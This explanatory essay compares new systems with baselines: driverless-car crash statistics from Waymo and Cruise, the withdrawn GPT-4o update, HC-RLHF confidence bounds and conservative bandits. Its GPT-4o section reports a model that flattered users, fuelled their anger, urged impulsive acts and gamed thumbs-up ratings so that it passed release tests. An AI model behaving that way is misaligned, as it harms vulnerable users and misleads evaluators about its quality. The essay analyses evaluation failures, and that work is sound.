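The relative standard for driverless cars is called a *positive risk balance*. Koopman and Widen trace it to a German ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles isn't justifiable unless they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) lists a quantitative risk balance as one example of a way to decide which risks are acceptable. According to UN News (2026), new UN rules require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft used a "competent and careful" driver as the standard.

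A positive risk balance compares total harm, so it is weaker than dominance. A fleet could achieve it by preventing many minor injuries while causing a few more deaths, depending on how an evaluator weighs the two.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes data that allow a stronger comparison. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. Both totals are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

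| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Injury, rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed, head-on crash | 13 | 9 | not significant |

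Waymo crashes less often than human drivers at both injury thresholds, as stochastic dominance requires. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The evidence is weaker for the least and most severe crashes. Waymo has to report even very slight contacts, while people don't report about 60 per cent of their property-damage crashes to the police, so the two records of minor crashes aren't comparable. For deaths, the record is still short. Koopman and Widen give a US average of about one death per 74 million miles, or between three and four deaths over Waymo's distance. With so few expected deaths, even a large improvement is hard to tell from luck.

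#### Groups of road users

The figures also support a safety claim about some groups. Injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and in all five areas where Waymo operates. The smallest reduction was 65 per cent, in Los Angeles. But the figures don't cover every group that might matter. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves total deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. They also quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Either could have a positive risk balance and even dominate human driving in the pooled data.

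#### Which human driver?

Waymo's benchmark covers all human driving in its areas, including drunk driving, so matching or beating that average doesn't establish that a system drives as well as a competent and careful person. Waymo says a benchmark for sober drivers is hard to build because nobody records how many miles they drive. However, a group of human drivers would need an injury-crash rate below about 18 per cent of the average to do better than Waymo's cars.

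The baseline could also be the same car with the automation switched off. Koopman and Widen describe a car with automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and a computer driver, which causes some. The car may be safer than the average vehicle on the road, but its owner would be even safer driving it by hand. They call this a *risk subsidy*. One driver-assistance feature may have had this effect. An analysis they cite estimated 11 per cent more crashes with the feature on than off, though the cars were still said to be much safer than the US average.

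### What a human driver would have done

Fleet data can't show how many of Waymo's 183 injury crashes a human driver would have avoided. Crashes are so rare that the bounds in *What's the Harm?*, applied to the crash rates, allow any number from zero to all 183.

Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that the public will judge each dramatic crash by whether a human driver would have done better, and will give companies almost no credit for crashes that didn't happen. This prediction about public acceptance doesn't show that people would be right to judge this way.

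Sometimes we can answer the question for a particular crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over the pedestrian and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging the pedestrian along the street. By Koopman's account, the taxi could have stopped before the impact only by reacting faster than an alert human, so a human driver might well have hit the pedestrian too. But no reasonable driver would have moved off again with someone under the car, so the pedestrian almost certainly would not have been dragged. Both conclusions hold regardless of Cruise's crash rate.

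Companies also make such claims in their own defence. After a Waymo car struck a child, the company cited a mathematical model in which another driver might have hit the child harder. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, calls this "tone-deaf". The model is at least the right kind of evidence, since it concerns that crash and not the fleet. But its result depends on assumptions about the other driver, such as how fast they would have approached and when they would have braked.

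#### Harms that strike at random

It would be a mistake to reject a system because it causes some crashes that a human driver would have avoided. Suppose injury crashes happen purely by chance, and on each mile a human driver has one with probability 3.77 in a million and the computer, independently, with probability 0.67 in a million, the rates in Waymo's data. On a mile where the computer has an injury crash, a human driver would have had a 99.9996 per cent chance of avoiding one. A human would therefore have avoided practically all of the 183 injury crashes in the data, even though the computer is more than five times as safe. Over the same miles, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes.

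Real crashes aren't pure luck. If another car runs a red light, for example, a human and a computer may both be unable to avoid a crash. But the calculation shows that "a human would have avoided this crash" can be true of nearly every crash without counting against the system.

When nobody can predict whom a harm will strike, we should ask whether anyone's prospects got worse. This still protects individuals, such as an exceptionally careful driver who has less than about 18 per cent of the average crash rate and might be worse off in a driverless taxi than at the wheel. It also matters whether the harm is really random. If a fleet's crashes happen mostly near emergency vehicles, emergency workers as a group may face a higher risk than before. Koopman and Widen add that people will object to a recognisable pattern of crashes that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if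 total harm has fallen.

A regulator can allow a fleet of self-driving cars because it reduces everyone's risk, and a court can still make the company pay when one of its cars runs a red light and hits someone. Courts judge the particular case, and Koopman and Widen point out that saving 1,000 lives doesn't excuse a homicide. Much of the disagreement over statistical safety disappears once we use separate standards for permission to drive and responsibility for a crash.

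### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*. The model tried to please users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed its tests.

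The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and now calls this the wrong decision.

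The larger problem was the score, though a good average may also have hidden a few users who did worse. With only two possible ratings, a higher share of thumbs-up means stochastic dominance in ratings. This implies dominance in benefit only if a higher rating never goes with a smaller benefit, but someone who is furious with a relative may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that makes them angrier.

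A stricter comparison using the same score wouldn't have helped. Even if OpenAI had shown that every user rated the new model at least as highly as the old one, the update would have been a Pareto improvement in ratings and just as sycophantic. The A/B test was also a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval without being more useful would probably do well on it.

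#### What would have caught it?

A test on stored prompts could have caught the problem. Suppose one conversation in 200 involves a personal crisis, and an update raises the share of harmful answers in those conversations from 2 to 6 per cent. An evaluator who tested each model on about 370 different crisis prompts, and could reliably recognise harmful answers, would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise. An A/B test would need about 75,000 conversations with each model to include that many crises. Someone would still have to find the harmful answers, because users might have rated them highly.

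OpenAI has said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. But evaluators can only test for problems they have thought of, and OpenAI admits that it hadn't focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It has therefore also committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. This rule would have stopped the April update. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how many good updates the rule will delay.

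Groups matter here too. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality can't suit them all. If one user in a thousand relied on the model in a crisis, that would be 500,000 people, and what happened to them would barely change an average over all users.

### High-confidence limits on expected cost

Another kind of guarantee directly limits the new model's average harm, and also limits the chance that the developer wrongly concludes the harm is within bounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, HC-RLHF. Like Safe RLHF, it aims to keep a language model's average harm below a limit $\tau$ during training, but it then tests the trained model on prompts set aside beforehand.

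The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train a candidate model on the training set under a stricter limit than $\tau$. The program adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, so that the candidate has some margin when it reaches the test.
3. Run the candidate on the $m$ prompts in the safety set and compute the average cost $\bar C$ and the standard deviation $s$. Accept the candidate only if

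$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau.$$

Here $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on $\delta$, the risk of error the developer will accept. If the candidate fails, the program returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

The left-hand side is an upper confidence limit on the true average. If the program accepts a model whose true average is above $\tau$, that average must also be above the confidence limit, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. For example, with 4,000 safety prompts, a standard deviation of 20 and $\delta = 0.1$, the program accepts a model only if its measured average is at least 0.4 below $\tau$.

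In 30 trials with a small model and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, that is just enough to put the failure rate below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but they used resampled data, so they were probably not fully independent. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues tried five limits, from 0 down to −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, and ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

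#### What the limit covers

The guarantee concerns an average over prompts, so it can support the claim that average harm is lower if the developer sets $\tau$ below the old model's average cost. It doesn't establish stochastic dominance or protect particular prompts. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 test prompts and more harmful on 29.

The test can easily miss rare disasters. The t-distribution gives the right limit only if the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is a reasonable assumption for large samples of ordinary costs. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 has a cost of a million. Such answers add 10 to the true average, but there is a 96 per cent chance that none of them appears among 4,000 safety prompts. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which needs only a known range of costs and doesn't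 assume normality. But with costs between 0 and a million, it would add a margin of about 17,000, and practically no model would pass.

The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee. Testing many candidates weakens it too. If a developer tests twenty, each just over the limit and each on fresh prompts, there is up to an 88 per cent chance that at least one passes when $\delta = 0.1$.

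### Conservative bandits

HC-RLHF tests a model before release, but some systems keep learning afterward by trying different options on real users. Even if such a system eventually beats the baseline, it may do worse in the meantime. Some people defend early driverless cars by arguing that extra deaths now will lead to far fewer later. *Conservative bandits* are learning methods that limit such temporary losses.

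A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards, where the learner sees only the reward of the option it picks. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) In the conservative version, one option is the baseline, with average reward $\mu_0$. If $\mu_{a_s}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $s$, the learner must satisfy, with high probability,

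$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The developer sets $\alpha$, the share of the baseline's reward it is willing to risk. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the learner's total reward so far must never fall more than 5 per cent below what the baseline would have earned. Because this applies at every $t$, the learner can't run up a large early loss, even if it would make up for it later.

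A typical algorithm picks the option with the best optimistic estimate, then calculates a pessimistic estimate of the total with that option. If that total meets the requirement, the algorithm uses the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline for that round.

Suppose the baseline succeeds 80 per cent of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the learner needs an average of 0.76 per round. Each round with the baseline earns 0.8 and adds 0.04 to the learner's reserve. An untested option might always fail, so trying it could use up 0.76 of the reserve. The learner therefore has to use the baseline 19 times before its first experiment. Once it has enough evidence that the new option succeeds more than 76 per cent of the time, it can use that option without limit.

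If every option the learner used dominated the baseline, the total would meet the requirement even with $\alpha = 0$. But meeting the requirement doesn't mean that every option dominates the baseline, because the requirement only covers the total. With 1,000 users and one round each, the learner could give 950 users the baseline and 50 an option that always fails. The expected total is 760 successes, exactly 95 per cent of the baseline's 800, so the guarantee holds although 50 users had no chance of success, and it would hold even if all 50 spoke the same language. To protect each group, a developer could run a separate account for each one, but a small group would then build up its reserve slowly and wait longer for improvements.

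This is a sensible way to limit losses that later gains can offset, such as lost sales or slightly worse recommendations, but not deaths, because 19 safe journeys don't justify risking a fatal one.
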